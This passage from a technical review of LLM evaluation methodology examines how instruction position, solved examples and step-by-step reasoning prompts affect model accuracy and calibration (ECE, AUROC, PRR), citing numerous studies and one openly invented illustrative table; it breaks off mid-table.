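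Re-scoring the stored replies could settle the question. For each of the ten cells, an evaluator would sort the replies under every template into correct label, wrong label or no label, accepting class names as well as letters, then recompute accuracy using the most probable label from the recorded first-token probabilities. If accuracy under the moved template returns to the level of the other templates, the drop came from the form of the replies. If the model gave most of its probability to a valid but wrong label, the template changed its answer. Showing that position was responsible would still require a test that moves the instruction without rewording it.

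### Tests that keep the wording fixed

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of instruction position on AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. They placed one sentence, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, either before or after each problem. Each of four DeepSeek-R1 distillations, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, attempted every problem 64 times. Moving the sentence changed every score by less than two percentage points. An exact repeat of the standard set-up, with the instruction after the problem, changed one AIME score by 1.4 points, so position had little effect beyond ordinary variation. These models reason at length before they answer, which may make them less sensitive to position than a model that replies with one word.

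Mao, Middleton and Niranjan (2023) found larger differences in an older study, *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?* They placed the prompt text before the input, after it or on both sides in ten tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Without solved examples, the best position beat the worst by an average of 5.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the model. No position was best across all tasks and models. Each task has at most 250 questions, so the best of three scores will exceed the worst by a few points by chance alone. The largest difference, 38 points, came from a film-recommendation task in which one of the changes also put the answer options before the request.

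Two of Mao and colleagues' results conflict with the audit. Without examples, position had almost no effect on three instruction-tuned models on SST-2, although this dataset had been part of their training. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on labelled examples with the prompt in different places. With 128 examples per label and an ordinary written prompt, position changed accuracy by 0.6 points on SST-2 and by 9.0 on RTE, a sentence-pair task similar to MNLI, whereas the audit found single-sentence tasks more sensitive. One possible reason for the reversal is that the audit's drops on short inputs reflect problems with the answer format, which fine-tuning would remove by teaching the model which labels to produce.

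An instruction's position can also affect how closely a model follows it. When Gupta and colleagues moved their request for a concise answer to the earlier turn without rewording it, the median reply grew from 175 to 509 characters for Llama-3.1-8B and from 276 to 797 for Qwen3-4B. A scorer that expects a short answer could mark the longer replies differently even if the model chose the same answer.

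The direction of the effect varies between models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) placed the same block of essay-writing rules in either the system prompt, which precedes the conversation, or the user's turn. Moving the block to the user's turn raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7, with no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5. Position within a list may matter less. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of up to ten and how often models followed it. Both studies measured instruction following, which can change without a change in accuracy.

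### Left-to-right attention

Most language models process text with causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of the token at position $t$, then

$$h_t=f(x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens up to that point. With the instruction first, the model can process a review while already knowing that it has to judge the sentiment. With the instruction last, it processes the review without knowing the task, but can interpret the instruction in light of the review. The final token, which produces the answer, can draw on everything in either order. Causal attention therefore explains why order can matter, but doesn't by itself determine where an instruction works best.

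Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this mechanism by moving a passage instead of an instruction. They tested 21 models on four reading-comprehension benchmarks, with the passage either before or after the question and its options. Mean accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, a difference of 14.7 points. They took the most probable of the four option letters as each model's answer, so differences in the form of the replies can't explain the gap. With the passage last, the models did hardly better than with no passage.

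The options come before the passage in that order, so their representations can't contain anything from it. The model has to match options to evidence at the very end. Ok and Lee tested this account in several ways:

- When they blocked the options' access to the passage in the better order, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is lower than the 54.5% of the reversed order, so the block did more damage than the reordering it was meant to imitate.
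- When they copied the options' internal representations from the better order into the worse one, accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
- When they repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points, which closes a little over half of the gap.
- Dream, a model whose tokens can also draw on later ones, had almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which uses a different mechanism from attention but still reads from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points.

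Asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap, to 7.5 points. In Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning reduced it from 11.8 points to 2.0. Reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt, so they can draw on both the options and the passage, which may also be why Zhu and colleagues found so little effect on AIME.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, had earlier found a similar gap on questions without answer options. Nine models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 49.9% with the passage before the question and 36.4% with the question first. They counted a reply as correct only if it contained the stored answer, so they missed many correct replies. For Llama 2 with the passage first, this method gave 58.1%, while a manual check of 100 replies gave 82%. They report no such check with the question first, so part of the difference could come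 from scoring.

Repeating the whole prompt should also help if causal attention is the problem, because every token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this on seven commercial and open models in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025). Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the mechanism predicts, and padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. But repetition also puts the reply instruction both before and after the question, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the instruction's position.

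### Distance and training format

A model may also make less use of an instruction that is far from the text it applies to. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this in *MGAL* (2026) on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model had to choose the sentence that filled a blank, and the instructions normally came at the end of the document. Moving them to the middle or to just after the opening section raised accuracy for nearby blanks and lowered it for distant ones. *BAMBOO* (2023) had reported that an instruction placed only at the start of a long text became less effective as the text grew, and that the best position varied with the dataset and the model.

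Models may also do better with the order they saw most often in training. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why putting the instruction after the problem works slightly better, but they did not test it. Mao and colleagues examined the templates used to train the Flan models, a family of instruct models. Most of the SST-2 templates put the review between the task description and the options, and two of the three Flan models did slightly better with prompt text on both sides of the review. In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), fine-tuning with the instruction after the input improved results on two text-generation tasks. This result shows that the position used in training matters, but not that a mismatch between training and testing causes the drop in an evaluation.

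Ok and Lee tested familiarity more directly. If instruction training had taught models to expect the passage first, instruct models should have a larger gap than base models. The gaps were similar, at 14.1 and 14.7 points, and five solved examples in the unfamiliar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Instruction training is therefore an unlikely cause. The comparison can't rule out an effect of pretraining, however, because base models also learn from text in which passages may usually precede questions.

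None of these mechanisms easily explains the audit's results. Ok and Lee's gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with long ones, and the effect of distance should also grow with input length. But the audit's largest drops, of more than 40 points, were on its short classification texts. Unrecognised replies or a moved label list would better explain these drops.

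### Calibration when only the position changes

No published study appears to have measured calibration while moving an unchanged task instruction. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE in every cell of their experiment, but for the moved template they report only how much normalisation changed it. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and Kang, who moved the cue "Answer:" from the user's turn to the start of the model's reply. Moving it changed the difference in ECE between verbal and token confidence by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.175 for changing the instruction's text. This suggests that wording matters more than the cue's position, but the result may not apply to moving a task instruction.

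The effect on calibration could be large. If a model's mean confidence stayed at 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.43, its ECE would be at least 0.47. But if accuracy fell only because the scorer could not parse the replies, the model's label probabilities might be as well calibrated as before. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the scorer parsed the replies correctly before they interpret a change in ECE.

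In the seven-template set, the reference template puts the instruction, S, before the question, and the moved template puts it after. Comparing their accuracy, normalised ECE and AUROC, with label comparison as the scorer, would supply the missing measurement. Two more templates would help to identify the mechanism. One puts S both before and after the question. If it does better than the moved template, the gain comes from stating the task before the question or from the repetition. The other adds a neutral sentence between the options and "Response:" in the reference template, which increases the distance from S to the answer without changing the order.

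## Adding three solved examples

Solved examples can raise a model's score without making it better at the task, because they also show the expected reply format and the possible answers. They can lower the score too, for instance by making the model favor the label in the last example.

Karmakar and Chatterjee do not report separate accuracy figures for their three-shot variant or say how they chose the examples. But each spread they report covers both the baseline and the three-shot prompt, so the examples cannot have changed accuracy by more than the spread. That limit is 1.4 points for Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro and 4.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge. For Gemma-3-4B on ARC-Challenge it is 37 points, so the effect there could be large or negligible.

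### Four things an example can do

If three other questions and their answers (B, D and B) come before the question about which object gives off its own light, they can affect the reply in four ways.

| Effect | In this prompt | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer format | A single letter is enough | Replace the example questions with filler and keep the answers |
| Reveal the label set | Answers are letters, though A and C never appear | List all valid labels in the prompts with and without examples |
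| Favour certain labels | B appears twice and comes last | Reorder the options inside the examples so that other letters are right |
| Teach the task | Each answer fits its question | Compare real examples with filler examples that have the same answers |

Reordering the options isolates the effect of the correct letters because the examples' content stays the same. Classification examples have no options to reorder, so the evaluator has to swap in an example with a different label, which also changes the text.

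Showing the format is not always enough. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, a base model, eight different examples from SST-2, and it classified 95.4% of reviews correctly. When they repeated a single example instead, accuracy was 82.0% with one method of repetition and 60.7% with another. The repeated example showed the format just as often, so format can't explain the gap. But it showed only one label, so the gap may reflect label bias as well as learning.

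### Label biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) provided the classic evidence on label bias in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, in versions with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. The smallest version scored 88.5% on SST-2 when the examples were a negative review followed by a positive one, but 51.3%, about the same as guessing, when the order was reversed. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

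Zhao and colleagues identified three biases behind this instability:

- **Majority-label bias** favours answers that appear often in the examples. On a fact-retrieval benchmark, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although repeating one was right only 24.7% of the time. This bias can make one example worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9% when they added a single example.
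- **Recency bias** favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, nearly 90% of predictions were negative. Recency also fits the order swap above, which majority-label bias can't explain because each label appeared once.
- **Common-token bias** favours words that are frequent in the training text. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, where all topics are equally common. This bias doesn't depend on the examples, but it adds to the other two.

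The biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities towards one label. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive. Its probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones, and raising the cut-off for a positive label from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given an accuracy of 94%.

### Correcting the bias

Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates this shift without any extra labelled data:

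1. Keep the examples, but replace the test review with a content-free input such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. A neutral input should get 0.5 for each, so the prompt favours "positive".
2. Run the real review. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the uncorrected answer is "positive".
3. Divide each probability by the one from step 1, which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33.
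4. Divide both results by their sum, 2.19. The corrected probabilities are about 0.39 and 0.61, and the answer becomes "negative".

In general, if $p_\ell$ is the probability of label $\ell$ for the real input and $b_\ell$ its probability for the content-free one, the corrected probability is

$$q_\ell=\frac{p_\ell/b_\ell}{\sum_k p_k/b_k}.$$

With two labels, this amounts to moving the cut-off. The model now answers "positive" only if that label's original probability is above 0.7.

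With four examples, the correction raised the smallest GPT-3's mean accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The standard deviation between example sets fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points, so the choice of examples still mattered. The choice of content-free input also mattered. In a test with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input and 79.4% with "the man."

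Despite its name, contextual calibration does not aim to match confidence to accuracy, which is what ECE measures, as Zhao and colleagues note. As an extreme case, suppose the model gives each of 100 reviews a probability of 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative, and all 100 are negative. The correction raises accuracy from 0 to 100%, but ECE only falls from 0.60 to 0.39, because the model is now always right but its confidence is only 0.61.

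Correcting for label bias can make ECE worse. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested a later method that estimates the bias from the model's predictions on the examples. It raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE over eight classification datasets from 0.257 to 0.278, with increases on six of the eight. They used a smoothed form of ECE that avoids hard bin boundaries.

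### What examples do for recent models

For strong recent models, much of the apparent benefit of worked examples on mathematics comes from the answer format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked instruct models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box. A common scorer for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, used the last number in the reply instead of the boxed answer. With this scorer, eight worked examples seemed to improve accuracy.

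To find out which part of the examples raised accuracy, they replaced more and more of the text with "xxx". The examples still helped somewhat when the question and solution were filler and only the closing phrase "So the answer is" remained. When they replaced that phrase too, accuracy returned to its level without examples. The models had been learning from the examples to end their replies in a way that suited the scorer.

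They then corrected the scorer and compared seven ways of choosing the examples. In most cases, prompts with examples did no better than the plain prompt. Some weaker or older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still gained clearly, so the worked solutions did help their reasoning.

A format problem could also explain part of a much larger gain. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, counted a GSM8K question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Eight examples raised the instruct version of Llama-3 70B from about 58% to 91.5%, and the base version from 90.8% to 95.4%. Munjal and colleagues conclude that instruct models depend more on examples. But the same jump would appear if, without examples, the instruct model had often written correct answers in a form the scorer missed. On another mathematics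 benchmark, they found that changing the scorer cut the gap between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B from 10.8 points to 0.8. They also sampled the 20 attempts differently for base and instruct models, so training alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

Examples didn't always help the base models either, lowering their scores in 6 of 16 comparisons. SmolLM-3B gained 6.8 points on GSM8K but lost 17.1 on a set of medical calculations.

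*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared classification prompts with no examples to prompts with four. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

| Dataset | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 87.8% | 88.6% | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| TREC-QC (type of question) | 93.0% | 93.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.5% | 96.0% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
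| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 85.4% | 86.7% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 82.8% | 83.9% | 32.1% | 43.9% |

They describe GPT-5.2's gains as typically 1% to 3% and Qwen3-8B's as often above 10%. These are relative changes in macro-F1, which weights every label equally. Qwen3-8B's largest gain, 37.8%, equals 16.6 macro-F1 points.

The gains on irony and sarcasm may come more from correcting a bias towards one label than from teaching the model the task. Guo and colleagues' standard prompt already lists the labels and fixes the form of the reply, so the examples have less to add there. Without examples, Qwen3-8B was right on only 32.1% of the sarcasm questions, which have two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably heavily biased towards the wrong label. Counts of how often it chose each label would show whether the four examples reduced this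 bias.

Label bias might also explain the one loss in the table. TREC-QC has six labels, so four examples leave out at least two of them, and the model may have chosen the missing labels less often. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the examples. But when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, four examples raised the model's accuracy on TREC-QC from 78.9% to 87.0%. Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose the examples or how much the results vary between sets, so GPT-5.2's gains of about one point could depend on which four they used.

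Correct examples can also lower a model's accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models on logic problems with eight examples, adding distracting material and shuffling the premises but keeping the solutions correct. On hard problems, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by 9.3% and Qwen2.5-72B's by 4.9%, while that of stronger recent models changed by no more than about 2%.

### Models trained to reason

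Examples with long worked solutions can do more damage to models trained to reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models, drawn from the Qwen3 family and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a large collection and added them to the prompt with their full reasoning. One example lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

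Wang and colleagues found two kinds of failure. Sometimes a model treated the test question as the same problem as the example and copied its steps. Other times, it failed to apply a useful method from the example. Accuracy improved when they let the model reason with one example in the prompt and removed the example before the model answered, but it remained lower than with no examples.

The length of the examples may contribute too. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that using fewer long examples restored some of the lost accuracy. Three short questions with one-letter answers, as in the audit, may therefore do much less harm.

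The evidence on reasoning-trained models is mixed. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) concludes that examples improve their performance and reduce overthinking. An evaluator therefore can't assume the direction of the effect and has to measure it for each model and kind of example.

When examples lower accuracy, testing the model with only one can help identify the cause. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In three models whose replies stayed well formed, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in accuracy. In two models whose replies became malformed, the first example caused at most 2% of the drop, and the drop grew as the prompt got longer.

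### Calibration with examples

Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy and calibration error often rose together when they added the first few examples. The table shows accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE), for LLaMA-30B, a base model. CB and RTE are both sentence-pair tasks.

| Dataset | No examples | One | Three | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.607 / 0.083 | 0.930 / 0.163 | 0.961 / 0.126 | 0.964 / 0.080 |
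| CB | 0.500 / 0.069 | 0.696 / 0.312 | 0.834 / 0.217 | 0.796 / 0.181 |
| RTE | 0.672 / 0.023 | 0.742 / 0.051 | 0.738 / 0.050 | 0.752 / 0.058 |
| AG News | 0.370 / 0.261 | 0.830 / 0.043 | 0.810 / 0.067 | 0.855 / 0.047 |

The exception is AG News, where ECE fell sharply with the first example. On SST-2, most of the higher ECE came from underconfidence, because the examples had raised accuracy more than confidence. Confidence never exceeds 1, so a model that is right 96.1% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.039 on average. At least 0.087 of the ECE of 0.126 must therefore come from underconfidence.

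In more recent work, Dhar and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose with the number of examples, but ECE improved only slightly. Averaged over three open-weight models, it fell from 0.190 with 3 to 10 examples to 0.181 with 5 to 15. ECE changed erratically on some tasks, and on a test of when a model should call a tool, it got worse while accuracy stayed stable.

The choice of examples made a larger difference. Dhar and colleagues chose them either at random or by similarity to the test question, and measured average ECE over eight datasets (four for Gemini).

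| Model | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 |

Similar examples lowered every model's average ECE across datasets, but not its ECE on every dataset. They may also have raised accuracy, which can lower ECE by itself.

The order of the examples also affects calibration. When Dhar and colleagues averaged Phi-4-mini's predictions over five orders of the same random examples, its ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.214, and it decreased on all eight datasets. Averaging makes the probabilities less extreme wherever the orders disagree, which would lower ECE in an overconfident model.

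Dhar and colleagues' own method uses the examples as a small test set. The model predicts the label of each example from the ones before it, and a separate network compares those predictions with the known labels and adjusts the model's confidence on the test question. With random examples, this reduced ECE to 0.072 for Phi-4-mini and 0.045 for Gemini. Three examples give the method very little data, and the network was trained only on predictions from the sixth position onwards. An evaluator who uses the method should also report the uncorrected ECE, because the corrected figure measures the model and the network together.

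Whether the audit's three examples improved calibration remains unknown, because Karmakar and Chatterjee report only how far normalisation moved ECE.

### Three examples are one draw from many

An evaluator can choose three examples, in order, from the 67,349 reviews in the SST-2 training set in about $3\times10^{14}$ ways. Testing only one of these choices measures the effect of that particular prompt, not the effect of adding examples in general.

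Evaluators should draw several sets of three solved examples, and four sets is a reasonable minimum. The examples should come from the training data, and none should appear among the test questions.

Labels should be balanced across the sets of examples. With three labels, as in MNLI, each set can contain one of each. With two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, three examples can't be split evenly, so half the sets should have two positive reviews and the other half two negative ones. With four answer options, each set should leave out a different letter, and the evaluator can reorder the options within the examples to get the letters needed.

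Three examples have six possible orders. Running only the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 puts each example last once, which balances recency bias with half as many prompts. Four sets of examples in three orders make 12 prompts, or 6,000 replies for 500 questions.

It helps to keep the examples in the same place relative to the instruction, because moving them can change accuracy. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) reports a mean accuracy over six datasets of 69.3% when the instruction came before the examples and 72.1% when it came after. The direction of the change varied by dataset, with a gain of 3.6 points on AG News and a loss of 5.7 points on another.

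Here is an invented result for a model that scores 76.0% without examples.

| Example set | Order 1-2-3 | Order 2-3-1 | Order 3-1-2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| B | 79.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| C | 74.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| D | 77.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.0% |

The average gain is 1.0 point, but a single prompt could have shown anything from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.8. The standard deviation of the four set means is 1.6 points, so the standard error of the average is $1.6/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.8 points. This standard error is a rough estimate because it comes from only four sets, and it doesn't include variation from the choice of test questions. The evaluator should report the average gain, the standard deviation between sets and the range between orders, which is largest for set C, at 5.0 points.

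The evaluator should likewise compute ECE and AUROC for each prompt and then average them, because pooling the answers first lets opposite errors from different prompts cancel within a bin. It is also worth recording how often the model predicts each label under each prompt. If predictions shift toward the last example's label when the order changes, recency bias is affecting the answers.

An evaluator can use less compute by drawing new examples for every test question, as Zhang and colleagues did. One run then covers many example sets and estimates their average effect, but it can't show how much results differ from one fixed prompt to another. If an application will always use the same three examples, the evaluator should test those three.

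## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt changes both how the model reaches its answer and how its confidence in that answer should be interpreted.

### What the request changes

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a multiple-choice question immediately, it has to choose the letter in one pass through its layers. If it first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, it makes 200 more passes, and each can use the text written so far. The model can write down an intermediate result, such as a subtotal, and use it later.

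Asking for step-by-step reasoning also makes replies harder to score. A scorer designed for one-letter replies can fail, as happened on ARC-Challenge in the 2026 audit, and a length limit can cut off the answer because it comes last.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with reasoning, 40 replies are cut off at the length limit, and 360 of the other 460 are right. Accuracy is 78.3% if the evaluator drops the unfinished replies and 72.0% if they count as wrong. With a higher limit, it could be anywhere from 72.0% to 80.0%. Dropping the unfinished replies can inflate accuracy because hard questions tend to need longer reasoning. Rerunning those 40 questions with a higher limit gives a better estimate than either rule.

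Long reasoning can also cause a model to answer in the wrong format. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of usable replies fell as they let models reason for longer, most clearly on GPQA, where the reasoning contains many equations.

### Models that reason by default

Developers now train many models to reason at length before every answer, so asking them to think step by step may add little. Mei and colleagues tested four such models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. One prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence, another asked for step-by-step analysis, and two were more elaborate. Averaged over the models, neither accuracy nor calibration depended much on the prompt.

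A "direct answer" from such a model may therefore still involve reasoning. In TextReasoningBench, the classification benchmark from the previous section, Guo and colleagues report an efficiency score, which is macro-F1 divided by the number of tokens used. Dividing macro-F1 by that score gives the token count. On AG News, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 19 times as many tokens for its direct answers as Llama-3.1-8B did. Asking for reasoning multiplied Llama's count by 21, GPT-5.2's by 2.6 and Gemini's by only 1.6. Gemini was probably already reasoning in its direct answers, so its two scores don't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

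To measure how a request for step-by-step reasoning affects a model with switchable reasoning, an evaluator needs four runs, one for each combination of built-in reasoning (on or off) and the request (present or absent). *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) switched off Qwen3's reasoning by starting the model's reply with an empty reasoning block.

The opposite problem may affect the audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee. One of their ten instruct models is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons by default, and four of the five templates limited its replies to 32 tokens. Many of its replies may have ended before reaching an answer.

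### Accuracy on classification tasks

Guo and colleagues used the same template for both conditions and added "Let's think step by step" for the second. They ran every combination five times at a temperature of 0.9, with up to 512 tokens per reply. The table shows mean accuracy without and with the request.

| Model | News topic (AG News) | Question type (TREC-QC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Irony (SemEval-2018) | Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) |
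|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.4 / 79.6 | 72.5 / 69.7 | 91.1 / 91.1 | 46.7 / 61.3 | 28.6 / 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 / 81.9 | 82.2 / 76.4 | 90.9 / 90.6 | 72.0 / 62.0 | 77.5 / 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 / 84.1 | 80.2 / 78.9 | 92.1 / 90.6 | 49.1 / 66.5 | 32.1 / 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.3 / 84.7 | 86.3 / 87.0 | 94.0 / 94.1 | 71.6 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 / 86.5 | 93.0 / 92.6 | 94.5 / 95.2 | 85.4 / 85.5 | 82.8 / 82.9 |

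Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on the sentiment task, where direct answers were already right more than 90% of the time. It lowered all three small models' accuracy on the question-type task. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on any task.

The large changes are on irony and sarcasm, and Guo and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with implied meaning. The sarcasm results also fit the label bias already suspected in the comparison with solved examples. Without reasoning, the three small models' accuracy on sarcasm ranged from 28.6% to 77.5%. With it, Gemma and Qwen improved greatly and Llama got much worse, which left all three between 50.1% and 58.6%, near the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o mini, which had started at 55.5%, also ended in that range. Asking for reasoning may have mainly removed each model's preference for one of the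 labels. Llama's macro-F1, which counts both labels equally, fell by 9.9 points while its accuracy fell by 21.3, so most of its new errors were probably on the more common label.

The shared template also requires the output to be exactly one label, which conflicts with the added request for reasoning. A model that follows the label requirement closely will reason less, so the table may understate the effect of a clearer request.

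More reasoning sometimes helped further. When Guo and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, Kimi-K2's accuracy on sarcasm rose to 77.2%, from 61.4% for direct answers and 62.3% for ordinary step-by-step replies. Qwen3-Max's accuracy fell to 67.3%, from 68.9% for ordinary step-by-step replies. Evaluators who report a gain from reasoning should therefore report how long the replies were.

### Does reasoning make a model less sensitive to the prompt?

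A model that works through a question step by step might recover from a typo that would mislead it if it answered right away. Romanou and colleagues tested this in *Brittlebench* with Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, adding typos and extra spaces to the questions and deleting function words.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
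| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning raised accuracy in both columns but reduced the loss by only 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38. That is a 15% reduction from the original loss. Romanou and colleagues report 17%, which is 0.41 divided by 2.38.

Even that small improvement may only reflect the model's higher accuracy when it reasoned, because the alterations increased its error rate by almost the same proportion either way. The error rate rose from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning, an increase of 35%, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with reasoning, an increase of 34%.

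The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. The table's figures imply gains of only 1.0 and 1.4 points, but in a separate count over 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 2.3 points. The estimates may differ because they use different sets of answers, since the table's figures appear beside a regression that includes more answers than the count. Both analyses exclude questions where a regular expression couldn't find an answer in the reply.

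Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the reasoning from 0 to 100. The alterations lowered the average rating by two to three points, and higher-rated reasoning led to a correct answer more often. They infer that reasoning protects a model only when the alteration leaves the reasoning intact. But GPT-5 had the correct answer while rating, and it may have rated reasoning lower for leading to a wrong option, even though its instructions were to ignore whether the model was right.

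### Three confidence figures for one answer

When a model answers directly, its first token is the answer, so an evaluator can measure the model's confidence from that token's probability. If the model reasons first, the evaluator can measure confidence in several places, and the results differ.

For the question about which object gives off its own light, the model given the step-by-step prompt assigns a probability of 0.95 to "The" as the first token and 0.05 to the four answer letters combined, including 0.03 to C. The evaluator samples ten complete replies. Seven give C as the answer, and three give A on the grounds that the Moon lights up the night. In all ten, once the reasoning has stated an answer, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the matching final letter.

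| Measure | Calculation | Confidence in C |
|---|---|---|
| First token, with label-set normalisation | 0.03/0.05 | 0.60 |
| Final letter, in a reply that chose C | Read directly | 0.99 |
| Agreement | 7 of 10 replies | 0.70 |

If the model produces these figures on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, the same answers have an ECE of 0.10 by the first measure, 0.29 by the second and zero by the third.

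The first figure describes what the model would have said without reasoning. The second mostly shows that the model can copy a conclusion it has just written. To see how agreement relates to it, let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ a piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer. Then

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

The final-letter probability is $P(a\mid x,r)$, which is conditioned on the one piece of reasoning the model wrote. Agreement estimates $P(a\mid x)$, which averages over all the reasoning it could have written. A direct answer has no $r$, so its token confidence is already $P(a\mid x)$. A fair comparison therefore sets a direct answer's token confidence against agreement after reasoning, not against the final-letter probability.

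Agreement has drawbacks too. It requires random sampling, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same reply every time. A share of 0.70 from ten replies has a standard error of 0.14, which falls to 0.06 with 50 replies. The share of the most common answer also tends to be slightly too high in small samples, because the evaluator picks that answer after seeing the replies.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study with a registered plan to compute ECE from token probabilities. The researchers then noticed that an answer named in the reasoning strongly biased the probability of the final choice. Averaging confidence over the whole reasoning text doesn't easily solve this, because much of the signal in such averages comes from the length of the reasoning, according to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026).

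### Token confidence gets worse at ranking answers

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared token confidence and agreement in models that answer questions about images. They ran the same instruct models with and without a request for reasoning, and measured token confidence from the final answer only.

The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator discards answers from the least to the most confident and tracks the error rate among the rest. PRR is 0 if this works no better than discarding at random and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any correct one. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the confidences. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with the request for step-by-step reasoning.

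| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR, token confidence | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% / 76.2% | 0.710 / 0.231 | 0.525 / 0.264 |
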